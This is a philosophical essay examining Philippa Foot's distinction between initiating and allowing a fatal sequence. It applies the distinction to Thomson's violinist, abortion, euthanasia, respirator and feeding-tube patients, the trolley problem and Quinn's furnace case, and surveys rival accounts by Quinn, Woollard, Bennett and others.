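The 1984 paper applies the idea of a sequence to a case in which one person's body is another's life support. The case is from the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion" (1971). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, a group of music lovers connects you, while you are asleep, to a famous violinist with a fatal illness. Only your body can keep him alive, and he will need it for about nine months. Thomson thinks you may detach yourself, although he will then die. She concludes that even if a fetus has all the rights of a person, those rights don't include the use of its mother's body, so abortion can sometimes be justified.

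Foot agrees that you may detach yourself, but she classifies this as refusing to save the violinist. He is using your body "in the way a respirator or a kidney machine is used". His illness started the fatal sequence, and by detaching yourself you let it take its course. You could be said to kill him, but she thinks this only shows again that the word "kill" isn't important. She puts detaching yourself in the same category as the doctors' decision to withhold the scarce drug. Charity or a duty of care might ordinarily require you to help, but she thinks your rights over your own body override that requirement.

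Unlike Ben, the violinist in Thomson's case presumably wants to live, and the barrier between him and death is a person who never agreed to that role. Neither difference changes the sequence, which runs from his illness to his death much as Ben's does. If Foot is right about the violinist, the case gives her account some of the independent support it lacked, because most people feel free to detach themselves from him before they have a theory about why.

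How the support is withdrawn matters. Kamm (1980), in *Problems in the Morality of Killing and Letting Die*, considers a man who is about to die of natural causes and whom a second person saves by taking him into their own body. The second person later wants him out before the nine months are over, and the only way to remove him is to kill him by a direct assault. Kamm argues that because he would already have died without the support, killing him would not be unjust, though it might still be wrong for other reasons. On Foot's account, the assault starts a new fatal sequence, so it belongs with the lethal injection even though the man was already dying when he was taken in. Similarly, detaching the violinist by pulling out a tube would be allowing harm, while detaching him with an axe would be doing harm. This natural result shows that a death counts as allowed only if the illness itself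 kills the person, not merely because the person had been ill.

### In jeopardy or only dependent

Foot disputes Thomson's comparison between the violinist and a fetus. The violinist was dying before anyone connected him. The fetus, she says, is "not in jeopardy because it is in its mother's womb", and merely depends on her as children depend on their parents for food. Nothing is killing the fetus until the abortion, which therefore originates the fatal sequence. The fetus dies through the agency of the mother who seeks the abortion. If a fetus has the moral status of a person, Foot thinks, abortion is at best like killing a patient for spare parts.

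Foot concludes that Thomson hasn't avoided the question of the fetus's moral status, which still has to be settled. She doesn't conclude that abortion is wrong. The usual objection to the violinist analogy is that he resembles at most a fetus conceived by rape, since nobody asked you before connecting him. Foot's objection would apply even in cases of rape, because a fetus conceived that way is no more ill than any other.

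Kamm had noticed the same difference four years earlier. She pointed out that the fetus didn't exist before it was inside the woman, and that it had never faced a threat of death that being there could have saved it from. She thought any argument from life support to abortion had to take these facts into account, but she didn't treat them as settling the matter.

Foot's comparison with feeding children is awkward for her. In 1967 she described a man who starves his child as allowing the child to die, even if he is a murderer. A child who needs feeding is dependent but otherwise well. If ceasing to feed the child is allowing, then a fetus's mere dependence can't make ending its support a case of doing. Foot can't reply that abortion is an act and starving a child an omission, because she has rejected that distinction.

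A different comparison would serve her better. Suppose someone takes a healthy child from its home and leaves it in a desert, where it dies of thirst. The child might also have died of thirst at home if nobody had given it water, but here the person who took it away started the sequence that led to its death. The child was safe at home and had not been put there as a rescue. The violinist was connected to you to save him from a danger, and by leaving you return him to it. On this reading, people are in jeopardy if the support is holding off something that was already killing them, and merely dependent if it isn't.

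On this reading, the two patients on respirators also differ. The anaesthetist's patient was breathing normally when he entered the operating theatre and needed the machine only because of the drug, so he depended on it without having been in jeopardy. Ben needed it because his muscles were failing, and his doctors connected it to save him from that. It is harder to say which description fits someone who has lived on a respirator for twenty years and is otherwise healthy.

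## From allowing to permitted: rights against interference and rights to aid

Even if Ben's doctor only allows him to die, it doesn't follow that the doctor may turn off the respirator, since a parent who lets a child starve also allows a death. So Foot has to explain why the rightness of an action should ever depend on whether we started a fatal sequence or let one continue. She wrote in 1984 that this "cannot be a magical difference", and that calling it an ultimate moral fact satisfies nobody. Her explanation is that starting a harmful sequence and letting one continue tend to violate different rights.

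We have rights to non-interference, which forbid other people from killing us, injuring us or taking our property, for example. We also have rights to goods or services, which oblige particular people to do something for us, as parents must support their children. Foot calls the duty not to interfere a negative duty and the duty to help a positive duty. In 1967 she also counted acts of charity as positive duties, though we may not strictly owe them to anyone.

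Foot (1977) thinks the right to life is mostly like the right to a private parking space. Nobody else may park there, but if snow blocks the space, normally nobody has to clear it for you. Similarly, everyone has to refrain from shooting you or poisoning your drink, but only some people, such as doctors, firemen and bodyguards, have to keep you alive.

Foot (1984) uses "interfering" to mean breaking into an existing sequence and starting a new one. So a person who initiates a fatal sequence violates the victim's right to non-interference, while a person who lets one run its course can usually violate only a right to aid. Special circumstances can override either right. We may destroy someone's house to stop a fire spreading (Anscombe's example), and we may break a promise for the same kind of reason. But interfering typically requires a stronger justification than withholding help. In some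 situations, then, a person's right to help is overridden or never existed while the right to non-interference still holds, and we may allow a death that we may not bring about.

### Rescue I and Rescue II

Foot's main illustration is a pair of cases in which we are hurrying in a jeep to save five people from the incoming tide. In Rescue I, we hear of one person in danger somewhere else. If we go to help him, the five will drown, so we drive on and he dies. In Rescue II, a man is stuck on the narrow, rocky road ahead of us. If we stop, he will eventually be all right, but the five will drown. To reach them, we would have to drive over him.

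In both cases we choose between one death and five, yet most of us think we may drive on in Rescue I but not in Rescue II. The man in Rescue I could ask us only for help, which the five need as well. The man in Rescue II needs no help to stay alive, because nothing threatens him except our jeep. The doctrine of double effect doesn't easily explain the difference, since his death wouldn't help us reach the five, and we would get to them faster if he weren't on the road.

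The same contrast separates the scarce drug case from "spare parts", in which doctors cut up one patient to get organs for five. As in the lethal gas case, the doctors would injure one person to help others. Foot thinks even the strictest duty to give aid carries less weight than a duty not to injure. For example, parents must feed their children, but they may not commit murder to get the food.

In 1967 Foot also considered a tyrant who threatens to torture five people unless we torture one. If failing to prevent torture were as bad as torturing, we would have to do as he says, and anyone who wanted us to do something terrible could make it our duty by threatening something worse. Foot concludes that we may refuse, although we have a strong duty to rescue people from torture when we can do so without torturing anyone.

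Frowe (2007), in *Killing John to Save Mary*, develops a similar argument against Tooley. Tooley holds that, if the motives are the same, deliberately leaving a harmful process running is as bad as starting it. To avoid implying that a captured spy who keeps silent is as bad as the captor who tortures a child to make the spy talk, he exempts cases in which we would have to interfere with somebody else's actions. Frowe replies with two cases in which Betty watches Anna send a pram into a lake and does nothing. In one, Anna gives the pram a push and it rolls down a hill into the water. In the other, she pushes it all the way across a flat park. With the exemption, Betty is as bad as Anna on the hill but not in the park, though she seems equally to blame in both. Without it, our duty to stop other people's murders would be as strict as our duty not to commit murder.

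These arguments make it hard to deny that the distinction sometimes matters, unless we are willing to drive over the man in Rescue II, but they don't show how much it matters. In 1967 Foot said she wasn't arguing that we may never injure one person to help others, no matter how many lives are at stake.

### The child in the bath

Rachels's best-known argument in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* uses two bathtub stories. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones would also inherit if his cousin died, and goes into the bathroom intending to do the same. But as he enters, his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the boy's head back under, and watches him drown.

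Rachels thinks Jones is no better than Smith, and that it would be grotesque for Jones to plead that he only let the boy die. He therefore thinks that a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for humane reasons.

Foot agrees about Smith and Jones but not about the doctors. She says the two men fail in different virtues. Smith acts unjustly, because he does something to the child that he has no right to do, while Jones shows a glaring lack of charity. In 1984 she adds that Jones also neglects the special duty of care we owe children. Two wrongs of different kinds can be equally bad, yet in other circumstances only one of them may be wrong. If Jones had left the boy to save five other children drowning in the next room, he might have done nothing wrong. Smith could not defend drowning the boy by saying it would save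 the five.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Quinn's analogy with the police, who need less justification than your neighbours to enter your home without your permission. But an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a neighbour. So one right can be easier to override than another without being less serious to violate. The encyclopedia also reports Kagan's point that Rachels assumes moral factors add up, so that a factor that makes one case worse must make every case worse by the same amount, but we have no particular reason to think moral factors work this way.

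Kamm questions whether Smith and Jones are equally bad. She thinks that if killing one of the men would bring the child back to life, we could permissibly kill Smith but not Jones. I am less sure of this judgment than of Foot's reply, which doesn't depend on it.

### The soldier who wants to live

Foot replies to Rachels with a case in which killing someone would be kinder but still wrong. In her 1977 example, a retreating army has to leave its wounded behind in a desert or in snow, where they will starve or be captured by a cruel enemy. Soldiers have often shot their wounded comrades out of mercy in this situation. But Foot thinks that if a wounded man demands to be left alive, his comrades have no right to shoot him, even if he would be better off dead. She thinks they might still justifiably refuse to give him a drug that would prolong his life. His right to life gives him a claim to be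 left alone but, in this situation, no claim to the drug.

A possession that only harms its owner is a parallel case. We have no right to take it, though perhaps nobody has to fetch it back if it blows away. Rights depend on what the owner wants, not on what would be good for him. Foot doesn't think the comrades who spare the soldier lack charity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as saying that a man whose charity is limited only by his justice is "not less than perfect in charity".

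These examples also answer an objection that Holly Smith Goldman published in 1980. As Foot's 1981 reply presents it, Goldman argues that killing is worse than letting die only because harming people is worse than allowing harm to come to them. She concludes that the distinction can't matter in acceptable cases of euthanasia, because death is good for the patient and there is no harm to do or allow. Foot accepts this principle about harm but doesn't see why it should be the only reason for thinking killing worse. If the soldier's comrades shot him, they would violate his right even if they did him good.

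The soldier's right also depends on what he wants. Foot thinks that if he asks his comrades to shoot him, he cancels their duty not to, just as an owner can permit someone to destroy his property.

### What doctors owe their patients

The soldier's comrades may withhold the drug because, unlike doctors, they have no special duty to keep him alive. Foot says that people like doctors and firemen are not within their rights if they "merely refrain from interfering", because their agreement with the people they look after also requires them to help. A doctor who turns off the respirator of a patient who wants to go on living may therefore do wrong, although he only allows the death.

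How much a doctor owes is harder to say. Firemen and bodyguards have to preserve life, within reason, but doctors also have to relieve suffering, and sometimes they can't do both. Foot follows the lawyer George Fletcher, who argued that doctors owe what doctors generally do, because that is what patients can reasonably expect. If a treatment is part of normal practice, the patient can demand it even if it is bad for him. This protects patients from doctors who think they know best, but it also makes the patient's claim depend on custom. If doctors generally stopped using respirators after a month, it is not clear what a patient who wanted a second month could appeal to.

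Other patients' needs also limit what one patient can demand. In her reply to Foot's 1967 essay, Anscombe imagines a machine that keeps one patient alive but takes three people to operate, when those three could instead save several others. She thinks they may do either. Foot thought we couldn't spare all of a ward's resources for one dangerously ill person while crash victims were arriving. Neither treats leaving the patient as killing him for the sake of the others.

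Allowing a death can be wrong even when nobody started the fatal sequence, as happened with some babies with Down's syndrome. In the 1970s, some parents and doctors decided against a fairly simple operation on a baby with the syndrome whose intestine was blocked, and the baby died of dehydration and infection. Rachels objected that the baby was allowed to die because of the Down's syndrome, yet whether it lived depended on whether it happened to have a blocked intestine. Foot objected that most of these children could live reasonably contented lives, and that the doctors were usually thinking of the family or the burden on society.

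### Foot's verdicts on euthanasia

On Foot's definition, an act of euthanasia aims at the patient's own good. For each kind of euthanasia, she asks whether it is unjust, because it violates a right, and whether it is uncharitable. She uses "nonvoluntary" broadly here, to cover both patients who want to live and patients whose wishes nobody knows.

| | The patient asks to die | The patient has not asked to die |
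|---|---|---|
| **Active**, such as a lethal injection | Sometimes permissible | Never permissible |
| **Passive**, such as turning off a respirator | Sometimes permissible | Sometimes permissible, unless the patient has a right to the treatment |

Ben asked his doctor to take the respirator away, so turning it off violates no right of his. It might still be uncharitable if he is wrong about his prognosis, if his despair might lift, or if he wants to die only because he feels he is a burden. If he wants to die for other people's sake, ending his life isn't euthanasia as Foot defines it.

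A lethal injection at Ben's request would violate no right either, so Foot's own case for letting his doctor turn off the respirator doesn't depend on classing that act as allowing. The classification matters much more to people who think doctors may never kill, even when a patient asks them to.

On Foot's view, the classification matters most when a patient is suffering and can't say what he wants. Turning off his respirator may be permissible because it allows a fatal sequence to continue, but she would have to forbid it if it initiated one. Foot thinks we might just possibly presume that someone would not want doctors to keep him alive beyond a certain point, because so many people dread it, but not that he would want them to kill him. By the same reasoning, doctors have no right to give a dying baby a lethal injection, since a baby can't ask for one. Foot admits that staff have had to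 watch babies die slowly as a result.

Foot thinks death is neither good nor bad for a patient who is permanently unconscious and not suffering, so turning off his respirator isn't euthanasia. She suggests only that charity may not require strenuous efforts to keep him alive.

Foot was more cautious about the law than about particular cases. She favoured living wills, documents in which people state in advance what treatment they would refuse, but was very wary of legalising active euthanasia, even with consent, because people might pressure elderly relatives to ask for death, and patients who needed a lot of care might come to feel that they ought to ask. She also thought active euthanasia was easier to abuse than letting patients die, since Hitler's officials could not have killed so many people if they had been forced to wait until each victim needed life-saving treatment.

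### The beggar

It can be wrong merely to allow a death, even when we owe the person no particular service. Foot's example is the beggar we leave to starve because we want his body for medical research. On her account, he seems to be in the same position as the patient who doesn't get the scarce drug, since in both cases we withhold something from one person and save others.

In 1967 Foot explained this case by saying that we presumably see leaving the beggar to die as violating a negative duty. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of her account, because we don't interfere with him. In 1984 she said instead that we do wrong because we directly intend an evil, his death, and that not having started the sequence can't justify this. Passive euthanasia can escape this objection even though the doctor aims at death, because there the death is not an evil for the patient.

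So a doctor who turned off Ben's respirator to get his kidneys would be treating him like the beggar, at least if Ben still had a life worth living. Ben would die of the same cause as if the doctor had turned it off at his request. Foot had this kind of case in mind in 1967, when she mentioned controversies about prolonging the lives of dying patients whose eyes or kidneys doctors wanted for others.

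### The diverted tram

Foot's tram seems to be a case in which we may kill one person to save five. In 1967 she explained it by saying that the driver will kill somebody whatever he does. He has negative duties not to run over the five and not to run over the one, and since he can't fulfil both, he should do the least injury he can. By contrast, if a judge refuses to frame an innocent man and rioters kill their hostages as a result, he has failed to save the hostages but hasn't killed them.

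In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) showed that this explanation isn't enough. In her version, the driver has fainted, and you are a passer-by standing next to the switch. If you do nothing, you only let the five die, whereas if you turn the tram, you kill the one. Yet Thomson thinks you may turn it, so killing one can't always be worse than letting five die.

Thomson also raises a problem for the idea that we should kill as few people as possible. Suppose a surgeon has poisoned five patients, who will now die unless they get new organs. If he does nothing, he will have killed five people. If he cuts up a healthy visitor for organs, he will have killed only one, but he still may not do it. Perhaps the trolley driver's duty concerns only what he is about to do to people, not what he has already done, but she asks why the timing should matter so much.

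In Foot's 1984 paper, someone other than the driver can also divert the tram by switching the points, so she can't rely on the driver's conflict of duties there. She answers that this person diverts a fatal sequence and doesn't start a new one. In her comparison, we may not start a flood to put out a fire, even if the fire would kill more people, but we may divert a flood towards an area where it would drown fewer.

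This describes the difference between the two cases without explaining why it should matter to the man on the side track, who was in no danger until somebody switched the points. It also fits awkwardly with the rock in the tunnel, where Jones counts as the agent of the trapped man's death although the rock was already rolling. If Jones is the agent there, the person who switches the points seems to be the agent of the death on the side track. Foot would then have to say that the man on the side track has a right to non-interference but that it is overridden, and explain why the right of the man in Rescue II is not.

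Thomson later gave up the verdict that causes the trouble. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued in 2008 that the bystander may not turn the tram. She reasoned that few of us would turn it onto ourselves if we could, so we aren't entitled to turn it onto a stranger, just as we may not steal a wallet to give the money to charity. William FitzPatrick replied that we can have strong reason to limit the damage even when morality doesn't require us to sacrifice ourselves.

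Even if the bystander may turn the tram, this doesn't show that doing and allowing are morally equivalent. Kamm imagines five people on each track. If doing and allowing were equivalent, it wouldn't matter whether the bystander turned the tram, but it seems clear that he must leave it alone. Tooley accepts the opposite result in a case with one person on each side. A canister of lethal gas is about to kill Mary, and a passer-by can press a button that moves it to John. Tooley says the best thing would be to toss a coin. Frowe thinks John's being near Mary is no reason to let anyone kill him in her place, and most people would probably agree with her.

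### Why negative rights should be stronger

Foot tries to explain why starting a fatal sequence can be worse than allowing one. She argues that rights to non-interference are harder to override than rights to aid, but someone who doubted the original claim could reasonably doubt this one too.

Liu, in *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, objects that Foot gives no theoretical reason why negative rights should be stronger than positive rights and appeals only to our judgments about a few cases, such as the wounded soldier. Liu also cites Alastair Norcross's worry that we may think the right not to be poisoned is stronger than the right to be fed only because we already think that killing is worse than letting die. If so, the rights can't explain the difference between killing and letting die.

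The best-known attempt to supply a reason is Quinn's (1989) *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, which defended a rights-based view like Foot's but drew the line between doing and allowing differently. His argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes at length, starts from the man stuck on the road in Rescue II. If killing him were no harder to justify than letting others die, we could drive over him whenever other people stood to gain more than he would lose. When he stood to lose more, the balance of gains and losses would protect him, not his own refusal. So he would have no real say over what happened to his body, which would in effect belong to the community. Quinn concludes that our bodies are our own only if our say over them sometimes outweighs other people's greater needs.

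This is a better argument than an appeal to cases, because it gives a reason to care about non-interference that doesn't mention killing. It also explains why consent matters so much to Foot. If the right protects the soldier's say over his own life, he can refuse the bullet or ask for it.

Howard-Snyder replied that Quinn shows only that some rights must take priority, not that negative rights must. We could rank adults' rights above children's, or rights over the upper half of the body above rights over the lower half. These rankings would be arbitrary, but she sees nothing in Quinn's argument that makes his less so. That seems too harsh. The upper half of your body is no more yours than the lower half, whereas a right not to be cut up by other people has an obvious connection with having a say over yourself. But she is right that Quinn leaves a gap. A drowning man also loses all say over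 his body if nobody throws him a rope, so we need to know why having a say should require other people to leave us alone more than it requires them to help.

Woollard tries to fill this gap with the idea of imposition. People impose on you if they do something that has an unwanted effect on what is yours, or if morality makes your body or belongings available for their needs. For your body to be yours, you need protection against both, so there must be a rule against doing harm and some freedom to allow it. On this view, a duty to throw the rope imposes on the rescuer, which is why duties to aid can't be unlimited.

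The philosopher Kai Draper gives a related reason. A duty to help usually requires one particular action, while a duty not to interfere forbids one action and leaves you free to do anything else. Liu objects that we all benefit from other people's duties to help us, so it isn't clear why the loss of freedom should count for more than the protection we get in return.

Liu's own answer is that killing involves an additional evil. When someone dies because we failed to help, he loses his life and his authority over it. When we kill someone, he loses both, and we also unjustly interfere with his control over his life. To show that interference is bad in itself, Liu imagines a neuroscientist who builds a device to control your mind. The device doesn't work, so you lose nothing, but the neuroscientist has still wronged you.

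However, failing to help can also be wrong when nobody ends up worse off. Suppose I refuse to throw a rope to a drowning man, and a wave then carries him safely to the beach. He has lost nothing, but I still treated him badly. If refusing to help is an additional evil too, then killing and letting die involve the same number of evils. Liu considers a similar objection, that by refusing help we interfere with the drowning man's authority over us, and denies that the two kinds of interference are on a par. Anyone who gives extra weight to interference probably has to deny something like this, since they must explain why interfering with people is different from abandoning them. Quinn and Woollard come closest to explaining it, because they start from what it takes for a person's body to be his own.

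## Can the fatal sequence be picked out? The freezing neighbour and the stable patient

In her argument about rights, Foot assumes that we can tell when someone starts a fatal sequence and when he lets one continue. This is fairly easy in Ben's case, because his disease was destroying his nerves before his doctor touched the machine. It is harder when one person's help has kept another safe for years and the help then stops. We could say that the danger was there all along, or that it began when the help ended.

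### The neighbour's furnace

Quinn's 1989 paper contains the best-known case of this kind, which Woollard discusses in detail. A man has always fired up his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel. He never promised to, but he intends to go on doing it. Then an emergency threatens five other friends, who are just as close to him and as needy but live far away. He can save them only by leaving immediately. He goes, and his neighbour freezes to death.

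Quinn thinks the man clearly allows his neighbour to die. Foot would surely want to agree, since the case resembles Rescue I, where we leave one person to die so that we can save five. But her test requires a fatal sequence already under way, and Quinn can't find one. The neighbour wasn't freezing when the emergency arose, and he wasn't in danger of freezing in any familiar sense. Quinn adds that if we insist he was in danger, the danger consisted partly in what the man might fail to do.

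In Foot's sense, people forbear to prevent something only if they could step in. By the time the furnace goes out and the neighbour starts to freeze, the man is far away, so we can't say that he lets the freezing happen from then on. If he allowed the death, he did so by leaving while the house was still warm.

Samuel Rickless replied to Quinn in 1997 that there was a threat. The weather was getting worse, the neighbour was vulnerable to cold, and he couldn't light the furnace himself. Together these threatened his life, and the man had been holding off the threat until he was called away. Woollard agrees, and in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* she also argues that timing can't matter. Suppose you know that a boulder will crush a trapped man unless you free him, and you drive past because you are taking two badly injured people to hospital. You allow his death whether you pass while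 the boulder is rolling or several hours earlier. This seems right, because it would be strange if setting off sooner could turn an allowing into a killing.

Still, Rickless's answer is rather easy to give, because whenever someone dies for want of help, we can list his needs, his surroundings and his inability to cope with them, and call the list a threat. Quinn had anticipated this kind of move. He wrote that we could simply stipulate that any death that seems to arise from a failure to help continues an existing sequence, but that this looks like "falling back on the notion of inaction as fundamental". We would first decide that the agent had only failed to act, and then describe a threat to fit that decision.

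Foot's account would then be a roundabout version of Quinn's. Quinn holds that people do harm if their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allow harm if it is an inaction. The man's journey is an action, but it contributes to his neighbour's death only by explaining why he didn't light the furnace.

Quinn's account is also incomplete because, as Bennett objects in *Negation and Abstention*, it doesn't explain which things are kinds of action. If John pushes a vehicle off a cliff, and not pushing it is a kind of action, then the vehicle goes over because he failed to perform that action, and he absurdly counts as allowing its destruction.

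But the bigger difficulty for Foot is that turning off a respirator is an action on any reasonable view. Quinn's stipulation would cover deaths that result from a failure to help, but not the case of Ben's doctor. Quinn did suggest that some withdrawals of aid might need special treatment, though according to Woollard he never explained it. So Foot needs a way to find the fatal sequence without first asking whether anybody acted.

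### Patients who are not getting worse

Another patient, Clara, broke her neck twenty years ago, and the injury cut off the nerve signals to her breathing muscles. She has lived at home on a respirator ever since. Her condition is stable and she may live for decades, so in the everyday sense she isn't dying. Daniel had a stroke that permanently destroyed his ability to swallow, and he receives food and water through a tube into his stomach. If someone stops the feeding, he will probably die within a couple of weeks, mainly from lack of water.

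Neither kind of patient appears in Foot's 1984 paper or in the dispute about the furnace. The verdicts below extend those arguments to new cases, and Foot might have rejected some of them. The verdicts depend on what it takes for a sequence to be already under way.

We could require a fatal sequence to involve something that is getting worse now. Ben's doctor would then allow his death, because the disease is still advancing, but Clara's doctor would kill her by pressing the same kind of switch at the same request. Once Ben's disease had destroyed all the nerves that work his breathing muscles, nothing relevant would be getting worse, so pressing the switch in the autumn would count as killing him even if it would have counted as letting him die in the spring.

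Foot's own examples count against this reading. The water in a full bath stays still until someone pulls the plug, so an obstacle can hold back a sequence that has stopped moving or has never moved. In 1967 she said that forbearing to prevent requires a sequence "thought of as already in train", which leaves some room for cases in which nothing visible is happening.

At the other extreme, we could say that a fatal sequence is under way whenever a person would die without continuing help. That would include Ben, Clara, Daniel and the neighbour, but also every healthy baby and the fetus, which Foot says is merely dependent on its mother. She would then have to give up her claim that abortion starts a fatal sequence, because one would already be under way. The definition is also hard to limit. Everyone dies without air, so if we counted anything that keeps a person alive, not only help, a doctor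 who smothers a patient with a pillow would only be removing an obstacle to a sequence already under way.

A reading between these two fits Foot better. On this reading, a fatal sequence is under way if illness or injury has taken away an ability the person needed to stay alive. Clara's broken neck started a sequence that the respirator has held back for twenty years, as a plug holds back water. Daniel's stroke did the same. Babies haven't lost any ability, so they depend on other people without being in jeopardy. This reading also fits the practice Foot appeals to, since coroners sometimes trace a death to an injury many years old.

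It has problems, however. A person who could never breathe unaided hasn't lost that ability, so we would have to speak of abilities that people normally have, and then explain what "normally" means. The furnace case also becomes uncertain, because needing heat in winter is normal, and the neighbour may be unable to light a furnace because he is old.

| Is a fatal sequence already under way for... | if something must be getting worse now? | if illness or injury must have taken away a vital ability? | if the person need only depend on continuing help? |
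|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, whose disease is advancing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clara, stable on a respirator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Daniel, fed through a tube | No | Yes | Yes |
| The neighbour | Perhaps, as the weather worsens | Unclear | Yes |
| A healthy baby | No | No | Yes |
| A healthy fetus | No | No | Yes |

None of these readings separates the baby from the fetus, though Foot classes starving a child as allowing and abortion as doing. Woollard thinks the idea that a threat must exist beforehand misled Foot here. If a method of abortion only withdrew life support, as a parent might stop feeding a child, it would be irrelevant that the fetus wasn't in jeopardy.

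Daniel's feeding tube and Ben's respirator each give a patient something that everyone needs and that he can no longer get in the usual way. Daniel's case may seem different from Clara's because everyone needs food, so stopping his feeding may look like starving him. But if that made Daniel's doctor a killer, Ben's doctor should count as one too, since everyone also needs air.

The rough check that worked for Ben also works for Daniel if we apply it carefully. A person who can swallow could go on eating after a doctor took out the tube, but would die if the doctor also withheld all food and drink. So the answer depends on whether we describe the doctor as withdrawing the tube or withdrawing food, and in Daniel's case the doctor does both at once.

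Suppose another patient can swallow but has such severe dementia that he can't lift a spoon or remember to eat. Illness has taken away an ability he needs, so on the middle reading a fatal sequence is under way, and a nurse who stops feeding him allows his death. Many people would find it hard to distinguish this from starving a child. Foot can say that the nurse does wrong, since allowing a death can be as bad as murder when we owe the person care. But then his claim to be fed, not the sequence, explains why the two cases seem alike.

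### Would it have happened anyway?

On Bennett's reading of Foot, a threat is independent of a person if the harm would probably occur even if he did not exercise his agency. This would let us avoid deciding when a sequence begins. We can imagine that the person falls into a trance at the crucial moment and ask whether the harm would probably still happen. As Bennett notes, the definition needs adjusting for threats that come from other people, since you can also allow a harm that somebody else has set in motion.

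This test handles the furnace case very well. If the man had fallen into a trance, his neighbour would have frozen, so there was an independent threat and the man only allowed it to continue. We don't need to ask whether the neighbour was already in danger in any familiar sense.

This reading does not give Foot the result she needs in the respirator case. If Clara's doctor falls into a trance, the machine keeps running and Clara lives, so on this reading there is no independent threat and the doctor does harm by switching it off. But if Clara has a respirator that someone must restart each morning, and the doctor falls into a trance before restarting it, she dies, so a doctor who deliberately leaves it off only allows her death. The verdict would then depend on the design of the machine, and Foot introduced the morning respirator to rule that out.

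Bennett recognised that his reading turned Foot's distinction into a different one, which he calls active/passive and credits to the philosopher Alan Donagan. In this sense, people allow a harm if they could have prevented it and it would have happened even if they hadn't exercised their agency at all. Bennett thinks that the best way to clarify many attempts to analyse the distinction between doing and allowing is to turn them into Donagan's.

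He also sees no good reason to give Donagan's distinction moral weight. You can't have wrongly brought about a death in which your agency played no part, but it doesn't follow that you are less to blame when your agency did play a part and the death would have happened without it. "I could have prevented it, but I didn't" is very different from "I had nothing to do with it". So if Bennett were right about what Foot meant, she would lose both her verdict on the respirator and her reason for thinking the distinction matters morally.

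Woollard replies that this leaves out sequences. The probability of a harm doesn't determine which sequence produced it. When Sassan shot Victor, a second assassin was ready to fire, so Victor's death was close to certain whatever Sassan did. On a version of Bennett's test that takes other people's threats into account, Sassan would only have allowed the death, even though Victor died from Sassan's bullet.

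A variation that Bennett offers for another purpose supports the same conclusion. John feels the start of a muscular spasm that will make his body shove the parked vehicle. He could suppress it but chooses not to, and the vehicle goes over the cliff. By Donagan's test, John allowed this, because it would have happened without any exercise of his agency. Bennett suspects that few people will be comfortable with that description. A natural explanation, though Bennett doesn't give it, is that John's body pushed the vehicle over.

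### Part of the sequence, or only a condition of it

In her 2008 paper, Woollard reformulates Foot's account to remove its reference to pre-existing threats. On her version, people do a harm if their behaviour is part of the sequence that leads to it, whether they initiated or sustained that sequence. They allow a harm if it results from a sequence that they aren't part of but either enable to continue or fail to stop.

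Your behaviour can affect whether a sequence continues and still be outside it in this sense, as just a condition of its continuing.

In the furnace case, the fatal sequence consists of the cold weather, the furnace going out, the house cooling and the neighbour's body losing heat. The man's departure isn't part of that sequence, so he allowed the death whether or not the weather had turned cold before he left.

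We could, however, insert "the man didn't light the furnace" just before the furnace goes out, and the story would still make sense. Woollard raises this objection even though she agrees with Rickless that the failure to light the furnace isn't part of the sequence. She thinks that merely reporting this judgment dismisses Quinn too quickly, because he wanted to know why the failure isn't part of the sequence.

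Clara's case brings out how much depends on the answer. Here are two ways of telling how she would die.

- The injury paralysed her breathing muscles, so no air reached her lungs, her blood oxygen fell and her heart stopped.
- The doctor pressed a switch, the machine stopped, so no air reached her lungs, her blood oxygen fell and her heart stopped.

Both accounts are true, and they end in the same way. Foot would choose the one that starts with the injury and treat the switch as the removal of an obstacle. Someone who thinks the doctor kills Clara would choose the one that starts with the switch and treat the injury as background, as we treat an allergy when someone slips peanuts into the victim's food. Foot's choice looks natural for Ben because his disease is advancing, but Clara's injury is twenty years old and the switch is the only thing that has changed. Foot's choice could still be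 right for Clara, since an old dam still holds back water, but we need a reason for it other than wanting to treat Clara like Ben.

### Why theories of causation don't settle it

We often separate causes from conditions. We say that a dropped match caused a forest fire, and that dry leaves and oxygen were conditions for it. If philosophers had a good theory of this difference, we could use it to say which behaviour is part of a sequence. Woollard considers three families of theory and finds them inadequate for this purpose.

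On counterfactual theories, which the philosopher David Lewis developed, one event causes another, very roughly, if the second wouldn't have happened without the first. Clara wouldn't have died without the injury, and she wouldn't have died then if the doctor hadn't pressed the switch, so both are causes. So is the fact that no nurse came in and pumped air into her lungs by hand.

On John Mackie's theory, a cause is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect (an "INUS" condition, from the initials). Clara's injury, the stopped machine and the absence of anyone pumping air are together enough to kill her. None of them is enough alone, the combination wouldn't be enough without all three, and other combinations could also have killed her. So each counts as a cause.

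On either theory, we pick out one cause as "the real cause" because it interests us for some purpose. An engineer investigating the respirator would mention the switch, and a doctor teaching students about spinal injuries would mention the spine. This doesn't help us decide whether Clara's doctor killed her.

Bennett noted in his 1980 lectures that if a door slams because he doesn't grab it, his not grabbing it can easily be a cause of the slam under Lewis's or Mackie's theory of causation. We use "cause" more narrowly when we say that a person caused a door to close, but Bennett knew of no strong philosophical theory behind this use and thought our criteria for it were partly moral.

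McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, poses a dilemma about omissions. Either omissions never cause anything, or they cause far more than common sense allows. If the neighbour died because the man didn't light the furnace, he also died because the postman didn't. We don't usually mention the postman, perhaps because nobody expected him to light it. McGrath suggests that causation may therefore be partly normative, so that what caused a harm depends partly on what people were supposed to do. This would be a problem for Foot, because she wants to explain some of our duties by who originated a harm.

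Process theories do offer a real difference between causes and conditions. They hold that a physical process connects a cause to its effect, as when one billiard ball hits another. On a related proposal, a person is part of a sequence if energy passes, step by step, from him to the victim. No energy passes from the man to his freezing neighbour, and none passes from Clara's doctor to her lungs, since he only stops a machine that was moving air. Foot would welcome both results.

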